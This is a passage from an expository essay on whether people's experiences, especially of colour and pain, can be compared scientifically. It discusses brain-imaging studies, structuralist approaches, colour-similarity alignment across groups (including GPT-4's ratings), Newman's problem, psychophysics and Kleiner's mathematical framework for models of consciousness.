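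The correlation did not hold up in a larger study that Coghill helped to run. Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, scanned 101 people while heating their skin to 48 °C. Average ratings ran from 0.07 to 10 on a ten-point scale. The heat produced widespread brain activity, but the amount in each person had no detectable relation to that person's rating. An established brain "signature" of pain had a correlation of 0.002 with the ratings. The result was the same for cold in 73 people. Yet the researchers could still distinguish small differences in temperature within a person from the same scans.

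This could mean either that pain ratings are not comparable between people or that a scanner does not detect whatever makes one person's pain worse than another's. Hoeppli and colleagues favour the second explanation. The groups with high and low sensitivity did not differ on measures of anxiety, depression or catastrophising about pain, any of which might have biased their reports. The least sensitive group also needed larger increases above 43 °C before they reliably reported more pain, which suggests that they felt less pain.

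The temperature steps are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers derived them from the ratings. People who crowd mild pains together at the bottom of a scale would also need a bigger increase in temperature before their ratings changed. Similarly, the most sensitive group needed a bigger drop from 49 °C before they rated the heat as less unpleasant, as one would expect if their ratings were crowded near the top. But the scans don't give good reason to distrust the ratings either. Blood-flow signals differ between people for reasons that have little to do with neurons, such as the state of their blood vessels, so a scan can track changes within one person well and still be a poor guide to differences between people.

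Electrical recordings have done better on the narrower question of how well people can tell pain intensities apart. Zhang, Geng and Hu (2025), in *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity*, analysed six sets of scalp recordings from 633 people. They found that this ability correlated with how much a person's brain activity varied over time, but found no such correlation for stimuli that did not hurt. Experimenters can compare people's ability to tell two stimuli apart because they control the stimuli. But someone who distinguishes them well need not find either more painful than other people do.

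### Colours predicted from other people's brains

Bannert and Bartels's colour experiment bears on the quality of experience rather than its intensity. They used an algorithm trained on other people's brain activity to predict which colour a person was seeing. Their success shows that red, green and yellow light produce activity with a similar layout in different people's visual areas. If each brain had developed its own arrangement, the algorithm would have done no better than chance.

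Bannert and Bartels trained their algorithms on the colours of the rings on the screen. Suppose that Ben took part and that his red and green qualia were swapped. If his brain's activity patterns for red and green were swapped too, the algorithms would have classified his red rings as green. If his patterns were normal, the algorithms would have correctly classified the rings as red, even though they looked to him the way green rings look to other people. Kleiner warns that researchers may in this way confuse the neural correlates of an external signal with those of a quale.

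The method could test part of Nida-Rümelin's hypothesis. A pseudonormal man whose nerves kept their usual connections should respond to red light roughly as other people respond to green. At a rate of 14 in 10,000, a sample of 15 men would have only about a 2% chance of including such a man, so the experiment was far too small to test this. A researcher could look for pseudonormal men through their genes and then scan them. If their patterns were normal, the biological argument for swapped colours would lose most of its support. If their patterns were swapped, it would be natural to say that they saw red as green, assuming that the same patterns go with the same qualia in everyone.

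### Connecting two brains

A few authors have proposed abandoning the idea of privacy altogether. Hirstein starts from an argument against materialism: no physical states are private, all conscious states are private, and so no conscious states are physical. John Searle rejects the first premise and holds that conscious states are physical but private, whereas Hirstein rejects the second. He thinks that one person could directly experience another's conscious states, given the right connections between their brains.

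His proposal relies on the view that conscious perceptual representations are mainly in the temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back of the cortex, while the processes that attend to them, use them and give people their sense of self are mainly in the prefrontal lobes. Millions of nerve fibres connect the two areas. Surgeons would cut the fibres that link Ben's prefrontal lobes to his perceptual regions, branch the corresponding fibres in Ana's brain, and connect each branch to its nearest equivalent in Ben's. They would also have to make the connections with the thalamus that bind activity into a single conscious state. Ben might then report that what Ana calls "red" is actually green.

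Hirstein insists that Ana and Ben would both be aware of the same representation, rather than Ben getting a copy. If Ben had only a copy and disagreed with Ana about it, Ana would have more authority, since she had the original. Nobody has tried this, and Hirstein presents it as a thought experiment showing that privacy depends on how brains happen to be wired.

Ben's report would be harder to interpret than Hirstein suggests. To say that Ana's red is his green, Ben has to remember how green looked to him, and the surgeons have disconnected him from the regions that, on Hirstein's account, contained his perceptual representations. Hirstein also expects the two brains to need a tuning period. If Ben's prefrontal cortex learned then to treat Ana's signals as it used to treat his own, he would say that tomatoes look red whether or not her red resembled his. A switch that let him alternate between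 Ana's perceptual regions and his own within seconds would reduce both problems.

There would still be a deeper assumption, that Ana's representation has the same quality no matter whose prefrontal lobes use it. If how red looks depends partly on what the rest of the brain does with the representation, Ben's experience would match neither Ana's usual experience of red nor his own. Scientists still disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex contributes to experience or only to its use, so they cannot take this assumption for granted.

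### Copying a brain state

Tanaka and Tanabe (2019), in *CHANging Consciousness Epistemically (CHANCE)*, propose reproducing an experience instead of sharing it. Researchers would first manipulate their own brains to identify the smallest neural event that produces one specific experience whatever else the brain is doing. A researcher would check that she has the experience whenever the event occurs and loses it when any component of the event is missing. Researchers would then reproduce the event in other people. Since identical things share all their properties, identical neural events should produce identical experiences. Several scientists could then have Ana's experience of green, and Tanaka and Tanabe think the scientists' agreement would make it scientific data.

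The first step is extremely demanding because the event has to be sufficient for the experience in all circumstances, even if someone isolated it from the brain and kept it going in a jar. Tanaka and Tanabe defend this by imagining a whole brain in a jar from which someone removes every unnecessary part. That gives a reason to believe that a minimal system exists, but it doesn't show that this system would produce the same experience whatever was attached to it. They also admit that current techniques are far too imprecise for either step.

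They reply to the inverted spectrum that if the neural event produces red regardless of any other activity, it can't produce red in one person and green in another. This follows from their definition, but it is difficult to show that any event satisfies it. A researcher who triggers an event in her own brain a thousand times learns what it produces in her. She doesn't learn whether it produces the same in Ben, which was her original question, and she would need to know that before she could say she had completed the first step. The principle about identical things does not help, because an event in Ana's brain and an event in Ben's are two separate events of the same kind. They share their physical properties, but someone who believes in swapped qualia denies that they must share anything more.

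The proposal succeeds if exact physical duplicates have the same experiences. Most scientists would accept this premise, and CHANCE would then let them use it to compare people without relying on reports. But they would not have proved the premise, no matter how many people took part and agreed that the experience was green.

### Whether a private quality drops out of science

If every comparison needs a premise that no comparison can test, perhaps what people are trying to compare does not belong in science. Manzotti and Perconti (2026), in *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons*, revive Dennett's attack on qualia, which they define as properties of experience that are intrinsic, private, ineffable and directly accessible to introspection. They argue that if Ana's quale affects what she says, remembers or does, it is part of the causal workings of her body, and scientists can study it like the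 rest. If it has no effect, they say, it explains nothing, including her report that she sees green.

They add that neuroscientists could never recognise a quale so defined. Whatever neural process a scientist found for green, someone could always call it a mere correlate and say that the quale was something more. Physicists, by contrast, can compare theories of dark matter without knowing what it is, because they know which gravitational effects it has to explain.

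Manzotti and Perconti do not deny that people have experiences or that experiences differ in quality. They even accept a modest kind of privacy, in that only the organism in which a pain happens undergoes it. But they think the kinds people sort their pains into, such as "burning", are public, because people learn them from others and can be corrected. They also concede that a lack of evidence for private qualities does not prove there are none.

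Kleiner's definition of qualia largely avoids this objection because it leaves open whether qualia are fundamental or only a consequence of how brains work. We have no method for comparing how green looks to Ana and to Ben, but this doesn't settle whether their experiences of green are the same or different, or whether they are intrinsic.

The history of taste research supports Kleiner up to a point. When scientists could only ask people whether a drink tasted strong, supertasters and nontasters gave the same answers about drinks they experienced differently. A scientist who concluded that there was no further difference would have been wrong. But Bartoshuk could find the difference because it showed up in the tones that people chose and in the number of papillae on their tongues, and Manzotti and Perconti think science can handle this kind of difference. Scientists could not find a swap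 of red and green in this way if it left no trace in anything Ana or Ben did, or in any part of their brains. Kleiner can say that the swap might still be real, but he needs to explain how a scientist could ever have a reason to believe in it.

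## Describing experiences by their relations to one another

A scientist would have reason to believe in a swap if it changed how Ben compares colours. To most people, orange looks closer to red than to blue. If Ben's colour experiences were matched to the wrong lights at random, he would probably disagree. People can make such comparisons without being able to say how orange looks, so a scientist can compare Ana's with Ben's.

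### Form and content

The philosopher Moritz Schlick thought that people can communicate the form of their experience even if they can't communicate its content. Chalmers agrees, noting that people can easily discuss whether two experiences are similar, or which is more intense, even if each is in some sense ineffable. Thomas Nagel thought that the structural features of perception might be easier to describe objectively, "even though something would be left out". For example, if Ana tells a man blind from birth that orange lies between red and yellow, he learns something true about her experience of orange without learning how orange looks.

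Kleiner, who draws on all three, takes as an axiom that qualia have relations that people can compare across individuals. His main examples are similarity and intensity, but he also lists inclusion, as when someone notices that a complex experience contains a simpler one she has had before. The axiom is easier to accept than the claim that Ana and Ben see the same green, because it only requires them to mean the same thing by "more similar". But people learn "similar" from shared examples, just as they learn "green". Someone who doubts that Ben's green is like Ana's could also doubt that the relation he calls "similar" is like the one she calls "similar".

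Fleming and Shea (2024) describe a bolder idea, the quality space hypothesis, that people experience each sensory state in relation to other possible ones. On this view, experiencing red already involves experiencing it as more like orange than green.

In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) distinguish the relations between experiences from the relations among the parts of a single experience, such as the colours and sounds of one moment. These parts affect each other. For example, a more saturated colour can change how large an object looks, and the apparent lighting can change how a grey square looks. A scientist can therefore learn from Ana's comparisons of colour patches how those patches look to her in that setting, but only indirectly how green looks to her in a busy street.

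### Twelve hues

An experience space is the set of labels for a range of experiences together with the relations between those experiences. Suppose Ana can see twelve hues, arranged in a circle so that every pair of neighbours looks equally different. She numbers them 0 to 11 in order around the circle. The distance between two hues is the number of steps between them by the shorter route, so it ranges from 0 to 6.

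A relabelling is a change of labels that preserves every recorded relation. If the scientist has recorded only the labels, Ana could have assigned the twelve numbers in 12! = 479,001,600 ways. Recording similarities rules out nearly all of these. For example, Ana can't swap only 1 and 5, because 0 and 1 would no longer be neighbours.

To count the relabellings that remain, start with hue 0, which can take any of the twelve places. Hue 1 must then take one of the two places next to it, and after that every other hue has only one possible place. That makes 12 × 2 = 24. Twelve of them turn the clock by *k* hours, and the other twelve also flip it over:

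*n* → *n* + *k* or *n* → *k* − *n*, counting round the clock.

These 24 changes form the automorphism group of the experience space. They are a group in the mathematical sense because doing any two in succession gives one of the 24, and Ana can undo each of them.

Since a turn can carry any hue to any other, the scientist learns nothing from the label "4" about which of the twelve experiences Ana is having. Kleiner calls the set of labels that could have stood in a label's place its equivalence class, and here all twelve labels form a single class. The scientist learns more from a pair of reports. If Ana says "1" and then "4", the scientist learns that the two experiences are three steps apart, but the same is true of 24 ordered pairs in all. From any pair of reports, the scientist can learn only which of the seven possible distances applies.

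Let red be 0, yellow 3, green 6 and blue 9. The swap *n* → 6 − *n*, one of the 24, exchanges Ben's red and green and leaves his yellow and blue unchanged. His similarity judgements would be identical to Ana's.

The labels become less ambiguous if some hue stands out in experience in a way that both people can recognise. Identifying that hue by its name or wavelength would only restore the calibration. Yellow might qualify, since at full strength it looks lighter than any other hue. If the scientist marks yellow as special, only two relabellings keep it in place. One changes nothing, and the other flips the clock about the line through yellow and blue, which is Ben's swap. The twelve hues now fall into seven classes: yellow, blue, and five pairs, such as red and green, whose members the scientist can't tell apart. Marking blue as well would not help, because it lies opposite yellow and the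 flip leaves it in place. Marking orange, at 1, would leave only one possible place for every label, because the flip moves orange to a yellowish green at 5.

| What the scientist records about the 12 hues | Relabellings left | Classes of hues she can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 479,001,600 | 1 |
| Similarity | 24 | 1 |
| Similarity, and that four evenly spaced hues look "pure" | 8 | 2 |
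| Similarity, and which hue is yellow | 2 | 7 |
| Similarity, and which hues are yellow and blue | 2 | 7 |
| Similarity, and which hues are yellow and orange | 1 | 12 |

The row for "pure" hues shows that agreeing that several hues are special doesn't settle which is which if nothing distinguishes them from one another.

Scientists can also learn more from a short report when they already know the structure of a person's experiences. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, compares such a structure to a map, which lets a hiker find her position from the angles between three landmarks. If a scientist already knows the place of every hue on Ana's clock, and Ana says that a new patch is one step from yellow and one step from orange, the patch must be hue 2. Two coarse answers are then enough to identify one experience out of twelve. Kleiner thinks scientists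 might use such structures to overcome the limited information in verbal reports, but how to do so is still an open question.

### How symmetrical real colours are

According to Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, colour scientists picture colours as a solid, with hue running around it, brightness increasing upwards and saturation increasing outwards from grey at the centre. Purple closes the ring of hues because it looks similar to both red and blue, although the light at the two ends of the visible spectrum differs most in wavelength. The ring is therefore a fact about how people see, and scientists could not have worked it out from the wavelengths.

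Kleiner treats this solid as a curved space with a distance between any two points, and its relabellings are the transformations that preserve all the distances. The number of relabellings depends on the solid's shape, which has to be measured. There are infinitely many if the solid is as regular as a ball, but only the one that changes nothing if it is as irregular as a potato.

In 1999 the vision scientist Stephen Palmer searched for symmetries in the space of colours. He concluded that reversing the order of the rainbow would be noticed, but that three other transformations might not be, depending on whether certain colour categories matter. More generally, he argued that behaviour can at best show that two people's experiences have the same structure, a limit he called the isomorphism constraint.

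English speakers call light red "pink" but have no equally basic everyday word for light green. If "pink" marks a real jump in how light red looks, a swap of red and green would eventually be detected, because Ben would find the jump among the light greens. If the word is only a quirk of vocabulary, it can't help detect the swap. Russian has a basic word for light blue, which suggests that at least some of these boundaries depend on language. The philosophers David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon have used the asymmetry of colour space to argue against the inverted spectrum, and whether their argument works depends partly on which asymmetries belong to the colours themselves.

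Learned associations raise the same doubt. People call red a "warm" colour, perhaps because embers are red. Embers look green to Ben, so he would have learned to call that look warm, and his answers would match Ana's. A relation can expose a swap only if it holds between the qualia regardless of which lights they go with.

People's colour spaces also differ in detail. Hansen imagines two people, Wy and Zed, who agree that light of 500 nanometres is unique green but disagree about whether 490 or 510 nanometres looks closer to it. If both are right about their own experience, the spacing of their hues differs, and relabelling the hues cannot turn one person's space exactly into the other's.

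Even one person's judgements do not fit a space perfectly. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* cites repeated findings that similarity judgements about colours, faces and objects can depend on the order of the two items. Researchers seldom take this into account.

Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026), in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, look for symmetry in how the brain processes colour. They propose that neural responses to hue change in step with rotations around a circle, even though the space of colours as people experience it may be quite lopsided. If two people's brains share this symmetry, each person's hues must form a closed loop, though one loop may be a stretched version of the other. Researchers could test this, but a shared loop would not establish which of one person's hues corresponds to which of the other's, and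 a rounder loop would allow more ways to match their hues.

### Matching colours without their names

Researchers usually compare two people's similarity ratings pair by pair. They match Ana's rating for red and orange with Ben's, do the same for every other pair of colors, and calculate a correlation. This assumes that the same patch gives both people the same experience, which is part of what the researchers want to find out.

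Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, avoided the assumption by leaving colour names out of the comparison. They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, and checked the reports of colour blindness with an online version of a standard test. Most of the colour-blind participants probably had difficulty with red and green. Each participant rated online how different the two colours looked in up to 162 pairs, chosen at random from the 4,371 possible pairs of 93 colours. One person's ratings were far too few to map all the colours, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and estimated a table of distances between all the colours from each pool.

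They then matched two such tables by a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Let *D*ᵢⱼ be the distance between colours *i* and *j* in the first group, and *D*′ₖₗ the distance between colours *k* and *l* in the second. A plan *G* says how strongly to pair each colour in one group with each colour in the other, giving every colour the same total weight. In essence, the method searches for the plan that makes this sum as small as possible:

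Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² *G*ᵢₖ *G*ⱼₗ, taken over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*.

The sum is small when colours that are close together in one group are paired with colours that are close together in the other. Suppose that for one group red and orange are 1 unit apart, orange and green 3, and red and green 4. For the other group, we know only that colours X and Y are 4 units apart, Y and Z 1, and X and Z 3. The only pairing that fits is Y with red, Z with orange and X with green. If all three distances had been equal, every pairing would have fitted and the method could not have chosen between them.

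With 93 colours there are more than 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one pairings, too many to try. Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 200 times with different settings and starting points and kept the plan with the smallest mismatch. They used the colour names only at the end, to check whether the plan matched red with red. They repeated the procedure with 20 random pairs of groups for each comparison.

| Groups compared | Right colour was the best match | Right colour was in the best three | Right colour was in the best five | Correlation between distance tables, in one example |
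|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% | |

Two groups with typical vision usually matched, and most wrong matches were near misses. People's ratings of these 93 colours also seem to have no large symmetry. If the ratings had described a space with a perfect red–green symmetry, the flipped pairing would have fitted as well as the correct one, and the search should have ended on the flipped pairing about half the time. Instead, the score was well above chance in all 20 comparisons. Kawakita and colleagues accept, however, that the ratings may reflect people's concepts of colours as well as how the colours look.

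The mismatch between typical and colour-blind groups is the more informative result. Their distance tables agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66, but almost no colour was matched with the same colour in the other group. This is probably because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind groups' space and far apart in the typical groups' space. Careless ratings can't explain the mismatch, because colour-blind groups matched each other at least as well as typical groups matched each other.

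These results are about group averages. Two averages over 128 people can look alike even if some of those people have unusual experience spaces, so the study doesn't show that Ana's space matches Ben's. The researchers estimate that mapping one person's space would take more than 4,000 ratings, nearly one for every pair. In a University of Tokyo press release, the team promises follow-up studies that match individuals.

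Kawakita and colleagues also conjecture that if two people's structures do not map onto each other exactly, their experiences must differ. Taken literally, this would mean that experiences differ even between groups of people with typical vision, since only about half of their colours had an exact match. Some of the mismatches surely come from noisy ratings and an imperfect search. To use the conjecture, a researcher would first have to know how much mismatch to expect between two people whose experiences were the same.

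### Noise and age

Noise was a problem in a similar study of children. In Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues asked children aged 3 to 12 in Japan and 6 to 8 in China to rate the similarity of pairs of nine colours on a four-point scale. Only about half of the three-year-olds finished the touch-screen version. The researchers concluded that the children's similarity structures were much like those of Japanese adults, with small changes with age in colour categories and in the division between warm and cool colours.

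Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, reanalysed the data and reproduced the same age trends without assuming that any child saw colours differently. They simulated children by adding noise to the answers of randomly chosen adults. They replaced 20 per cent of a simulated three-year-old's answers with random ones but only 5 per cent of a twelve-year-old's, and added extra scatter at younger ages. Because the lowest possible rating is 1, an adult rating near the bottom of the scale has little room to fall and a lot of room to rise, so scatter raises the average, and raises it more at younger ages.

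The reanalysis removes the evidence that average colour similarity changes with age. It doesn't show that nothing changes, and it doesn't affect the broader finding that children's judgements resemble adults'.

Bosten and Franklin also doubt that any similarity task can isolate qualia. Models of the basic colour signals early in the visual system account well for people's similarity ratings, and a difference at any stage, from the cones to the cortex, could change the ratings. This also applies to the colour-blind groups, whose results are roughly what one would predict from their cones. An early difference would normally change how colours look as well, so the ratings can still carry information about experience. But scientists can't use them to identify which differences in processing matter to experience.

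### Same structure, different quality

Suppose researchers map Ana and Ben individually and find that their colours match one to one. An earlier abstract of the colour study, also titled *Is my "red" your "red"?*, stated that one typical person's "red" "is indeed" another's, "from a structural perspective". The 2025 article more cautiously calls the two "relationally equivalent".

Moharramipour and Lau wrote an open review of a 2023 version. In *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023*, the team replied that the review had misunderstood them, but also that they had toned down some philosophical overreach. They separated two propositions:

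1. If two people's similarity relations are identical, their qualia are identical.
2. If two people's qualia are identical, their similarity relations are identical.

The team assumes that people with the same qualia must pass the matching test, but leaves open that people with different qualia might pass it too.

How much the test rules out depends on how Ben differs from Ana. He might have the same colour experiences as she does, but in response to different lights. By the second proposition, his ratings must follow his experiences, so they could match Ana's only if the swap were a symmetry of the colours, meaning that it preserved all the relations between them. If colours have no symmetry, a perfect match rules out this kind of difference. Their shared use of the word "green" could not rule it out, because they could both use the word however their experiences were swapped.

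Ben's colours could instead be ones Ana has never had, arranged in the same way as hers. No asymmetry could reveal this difference, because the relations between the colours would be the same. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen similarly objects that people could see every colour differently while the overall structure stayed the same. He attributes to the researchers the hypothesis that the same structure means the same experience. This is their first proposition, but it is stronger than what they claim. His objection does count against news coverage that presented the study as strong evidence that people share the same experiences of colour.

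The same team had already studied a case of similarity structure without any obvious experienced quality. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) gave the 93 colours as written codes to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI language models, and asked for similarity ratings. When they aligned each model's ratings with the pooled ratings of people with typical vision, 91.4 per cent of colours matched for GPT-4 and 11.8 per cent for GPT-3.5. Similarities calculated from LAB and RGB, two standard ways of specifying colours by numbers, matched for only about 4 and 5 per cent, so GPT-4 was not just calculating similarity from the codes in one of these ways.

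GPT-4 had learned from a vast amount of text by people who see colours, which may be enough to reproduce the structure of their judgements. Kawakita and colleagues do not conclude that it has colour experiences. The example shows that a matching structure is not enough to establish that something has experience. This matters less for Ana and Ben, because we already grant that both have experiences and are asking only whether the experiences are alike. Oizumi and colleagues likewise limit their proposal to systems that we have independent reason to think are conscious.

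Different kinds of structuralists disagree about the case of unfamiliar colours. Lee and Fink, in *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, define methodological structuralists as people who think that scientific methods give us knowledge only of the structural features of consciousness. On this view, Ben might have colours that Ana has never had, and scientists could not find out. Ontic structuralists think that structure is all there is to consciousness. They would say that Ben's colours are the same as Ana's, because colours with the same relations to one another are the same colours. Matching experiments can't settle who is right, because both groups expect the same ratings. Kleiner's view is closer to the methodological one, but he hopes that science can go further than that view allows.

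### Newman's problem

Saying that experience has a structure at all also raises a difficulty, which the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 in response to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. Newman considered the claim that some relation, about which we know nothing else, gives the external world a certain structure. He showed that any collection with the right number of members can have any structure.

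In mathematics, a relation between things is just a set of pairs. For twelve coins in a drawer, the pairs (coin 1, coin 2), (coin 2, coin 3) and so on, ending with (coin 12, coin 1), form a relation that arranges the coins in a circle, wherever they lie in the drawer. Other sets of pairs would arrange them in a line or a family tree. Any twelve things can be arranged in a circle this way, so the statement "there is a relation that arranges Ana's twelve hues in a circle" implies only that she has twelve hues.

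Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, shows that common accounts of experience spaces have this difficulty. They require that the points of the space be features of experience and that the relation between them exist. But a relation is a set of pairs of points, which exists whenever the points do, so the second requirement adds nothing. Depending on the kind of structuralism, the number of features would then be all that anyone could know about experience, or all there was to it.

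An experimenter can tell human participants which relation she means. Kawakita and colleagues asked people how similar two colours looked, and the participants understood the question because they shared a language with the experimenters and knew from their own experience what it is for two colours to look alike. Kleiner notes that this approach does not work for animals, which have no suitable language, or for language models, which do not use words as we do. When GPT-4 returns a number for two colour codes, the number may depend on how people write about the colours and need not represent any experienced similarity.

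Other philosophers have responded differently. Chalmers follows Rudolf Carnap in admitting only natural relations, which excludes lists made up for the purpose, and infers that a purely logical description of the world always needs something extra. William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup take the problem to show that consciousness must have intrinsic qualities. Holger Lyre adapts Russell's reply to Newman, which was that we are directly acquainted with some relations, such as those of space and time, because our sense organs preserve them.

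Kleiner instead changes what it means for experience to have a structure. In the usual accounts, only the points of the space have to correspond to something in experience. He requires this of the relation too. Roughly, some feature of experience has to change when the relation changes, and only then. The similarity of colours passes this test: if someone alters a patch so that it is no longer next to orange in the space, Ana will notice that it looks less like orange. A circle in which her hues are ordered by lottery fails it, because they would look the same if the lottery had come out differently. The claim that Ana's hues form a circle of similarity is therefore no longer trivial, since it could be false.

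Kleiner's condition specifies what would make a claim about structure true, but a scientist also needs a way to find out whether it is true. Ana can tell the scientist whether two hues look alike. A bat can't report its experience, so the scientist would need some other way to discover which feature of that experience a given relation corresponds to.

It is also debatable whether the condition keeps the description purely structural. Kleiner thinks his result challenges Chalmers's conclusion that something extra is always necessary. But Ana knows what experienced similarity is only because she has experiences, so an ontic structuralist who relies on it may have brought back a quality that was supposed to be nothing more than structure. A methodological structuralist can accept this more easily.

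The condition also does not reduce the number of relabellings. Twelve evenly spaced hues have 24 relabellings whether similarity is something people experience or only a list of pairs, and Ben's unfamiliar colours would satisfy the condition just as Ana's do. To say more about which quale Ana has, a scientist has to connect her experiences with something outside them. Kleiner proposes doing this through laws that link experience with physical states.

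## Describing experiences through a theory

Laws that connect sensations with something physical are much older than brain scanning. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics, which studies how the strength of a sensation depends on the strength of the stimulus. Later psychologists disagreed about how to measure a sensation's strength. S. S. Stevens asked people to give it a number, whereas L. L. Thurstone used a model to infer it from their choices.

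### Numbers and choices

Stevens, who worked at Harvard, presented tones or lights of various intensities and asked people to give each one a number in proportion to how strong it seemed. The average numbers usually followed a power law,

*S* = *kI*ⁿ,

where *S* is the strength of the sensation, *I* is the intensity of the stimulus, *k* depends on the units, and the exponent *n* depends on the sense. For loudness *n* is about 0.3, so a tone with ten times the intensity sounds about twice as loud. For electric shocks it is about 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel roughly eleven times as strong.

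Magnitude estimation is direct reference with numbers as the labels, and it depends on people's numbers being proportional to their sensations. Suppose Ana instead reports the square of how loud a tone sounds to her. Her numbers will still follow a power law, but with twice the exponent, and they won't reveal the squaring. If she squares her numbers for every sense, asking her to match the brightness of a light to the loudness of a tone won't reveal it either, because sensations of equal strength have equal squares.

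Thurstone published a different method in 1927. He asked people only which of two stimuli was stronger. He assumed that the sensation a stimulus produces varies from trial to trial around an average, following the bell-shaped normal distribution. On each trial, Ana chooses the stimulus that happens to produce the stronger sensation. She will nearly always choose the same stimulus if the averages are far apart, but her choice will often change if they are close.

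In the simplest version of the model, both sensations vary independently and by the same amount, the noise unit. The difference between them then varies by √2 noise units. If Ana judges A stronger than B on a proportion *P* of trials, the distance between the two averages is

*d* = √2 × *z*(*P*),

where *z*(*P*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a proportion *P* of a normal distribution below it. Suppose she chooses A on 76 per cent of trials. Since *z*(0.76) is about 0.71, the distance is 1.41 × 0.71, or 1.0 noise unit.

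That figure depends on assumptions about noise. If A's sensations vary twice as much as B's, the same 76 per cent implies a distance of about 1.6 times B's noise. If the two sensations tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.5, the distance is only 0.7 times B's noise.

An experimenter can test these assumptions, though. Suppose Ana also judges B stronger than a third stimulus, C, on 76 per cent of trials. In the equal-noise model A and C are then 2.0 units apart, and she should judge A stronger than C on 92 per cent of trials. If she does so on only 80 per cent, at least one assumption is wrong. A result near 92 per cent would be weaker evidence for the assumptions, because a rival model with a slightly different distribution predicts 91 per cent, and telling the two apart would take thousands of trials.

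Thurstone's method therefore gives a scientist some protection that Stevens's lacks, but it doesn't make Ana's sensations comparable with Ben's. If Ben's sensations and noise were both three times as large as Ana's, he would make the same choices as she does. The model fixes distances between sensations only up to a change of scale that also applies to the noise. Kleiner's framework for theories of consciousness uses a similar joint change, with brain states in place of noise.

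### Laws that survive a change of labels

Kleiner does not propose a particular law connecting experience with the brain. He describes the form that any such law must have if people are free to choose labels for their own qualia. For one person, the construction goes as follows:

1. Choose a physical theory, such as a model of Ana's neurons, and let *P* be the set of physical states it allows.
2. Let *E* be Ana's experience space.
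3. Describe Ana at any moment by a pair (*e*, *p*), which combines a label from *E* with a state from *P*. With several people, use one copy of *E* for each.
4. State laws that select, from all the conceivable sequences of pairs over time, those that can really occur.
5. Relabel the qualia in each allowed sequence, and check that the result is also an allowed sequence.

Kleiner thinks that every scientific theory of consciousness has to describe both experience and the physical world, whatever its metaphysics. A physicalist still has to say which experience goes with a brain state, and an idealist, who thinks that experience is fundamental, has to explain why there seems to be a physical world.

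The fifth and last step is the distinctive one. Ana could have labelled her qualia differently without changing what she experiences, so Kleiner argues that her choice of labels must not affect which sequences the theory allows. In physics terms, relabelling must be a symmetry of the theory, meaning that it turns solutions into solutions. Kleiner compares this with general relativity, which is well defined whichever coordinates a physicist uses. He calls a theory that reaches the fourth step a pre-model, and only one that also passes the fifth a "model of consciousness".

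However, he does not require the physical half of the pair to stay the same. If *s* is a relabelling, the transformation takes

(*e*, *p*) to (*s*(*e*), *p*′),

where *p*′ may be a different physical state from *p*, and which one it is depends on the theory's laws. In his Lemma 2, Kleiner proves that direct reference is the special case in which *p*′ always equals *p*. In that case a scientist who wants to link qualia with the brain can use only what remains of Ana's labels once she has removed everything arbitrary about them. With a law, she can reverse the order. She first writes down a link between particular labels and particular brain states, then removes the arbitrariness from the whole. Kleiner claims that the second order lets a theory address individual qualia "to a certain extent", and that the difference could have large empirical consequences.

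### Two qualia and two brain states

The smallest example has two qualia, *a* and *b*, about which the scientist knows only that they differ. There are two relabellings, one that swaps them and one that changes nothing. Suppose a law pairs *a* with brain state *p*₁ and *b* with brain state *p*₂, and so excludes the pairs (*b*, *p*₁) and (*a*, *p*₂).

If Ana swaps her labels and the brain states stay the same, (*a*, *p*₁) becomes (*b*, *p*₁), which the law excludes, so the law fails the fifth step. Kleiner describes two ways to repair such a law. The scientist could weaken it until it assigns "*a* or *b*" to each brain state, but then it could not pick out either quale. Or she could let the relabelling swap the brain states as well, so that (*a*, *p*₁) becomes (*b*, *p*₂). Kleiner favours the second option. In general, when Ana relabels the quale that goes with a state, he replaces the state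 with one that the law pairs with the new label.

Each method treats pairs that differ only by a relabelling as equivalent, but they group the pairs differently.

| Method | What a swap of labels does to the brain states | Pairs that count as equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reference | Leaves them alone | (*a*, *p*₁) and (*b*, *p*₁); (*a*, *p*₂) and (*b*, *p*₂) |
| Kleiner's law | Swaps them too | (*a*, *p*₁) and (*b*, *p*₂); (*b*, *p*₁) and (*a*, *p*₂) |

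With direct reference, a scientist who has one pair of observations knows only which brain state occurred. If she also has an observation from the other state, she can tell whether the two states go with the same quale. When Ana reports "*a*" in *p*₁ and "*b*" in *p*₂, the swapped record has "*b*" in *p*₁ and "*a*" in *p*₂, and the qualia differ in both.

The law puts the allowed pairs in one class and the excluded pairs in another. This seems to improve on direct reference, which puts an allowed pair and an excluded pair in the same class, so that the scientist can't state the law. But Kleiner grants that the law does not specify which quale Ana has in *p*₁. Because the scientist formulated the law relative to Ana's labels, it establishes only that *p*₁ determines one of the equivalent qualia.

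### Renaming a quale does not change a brain

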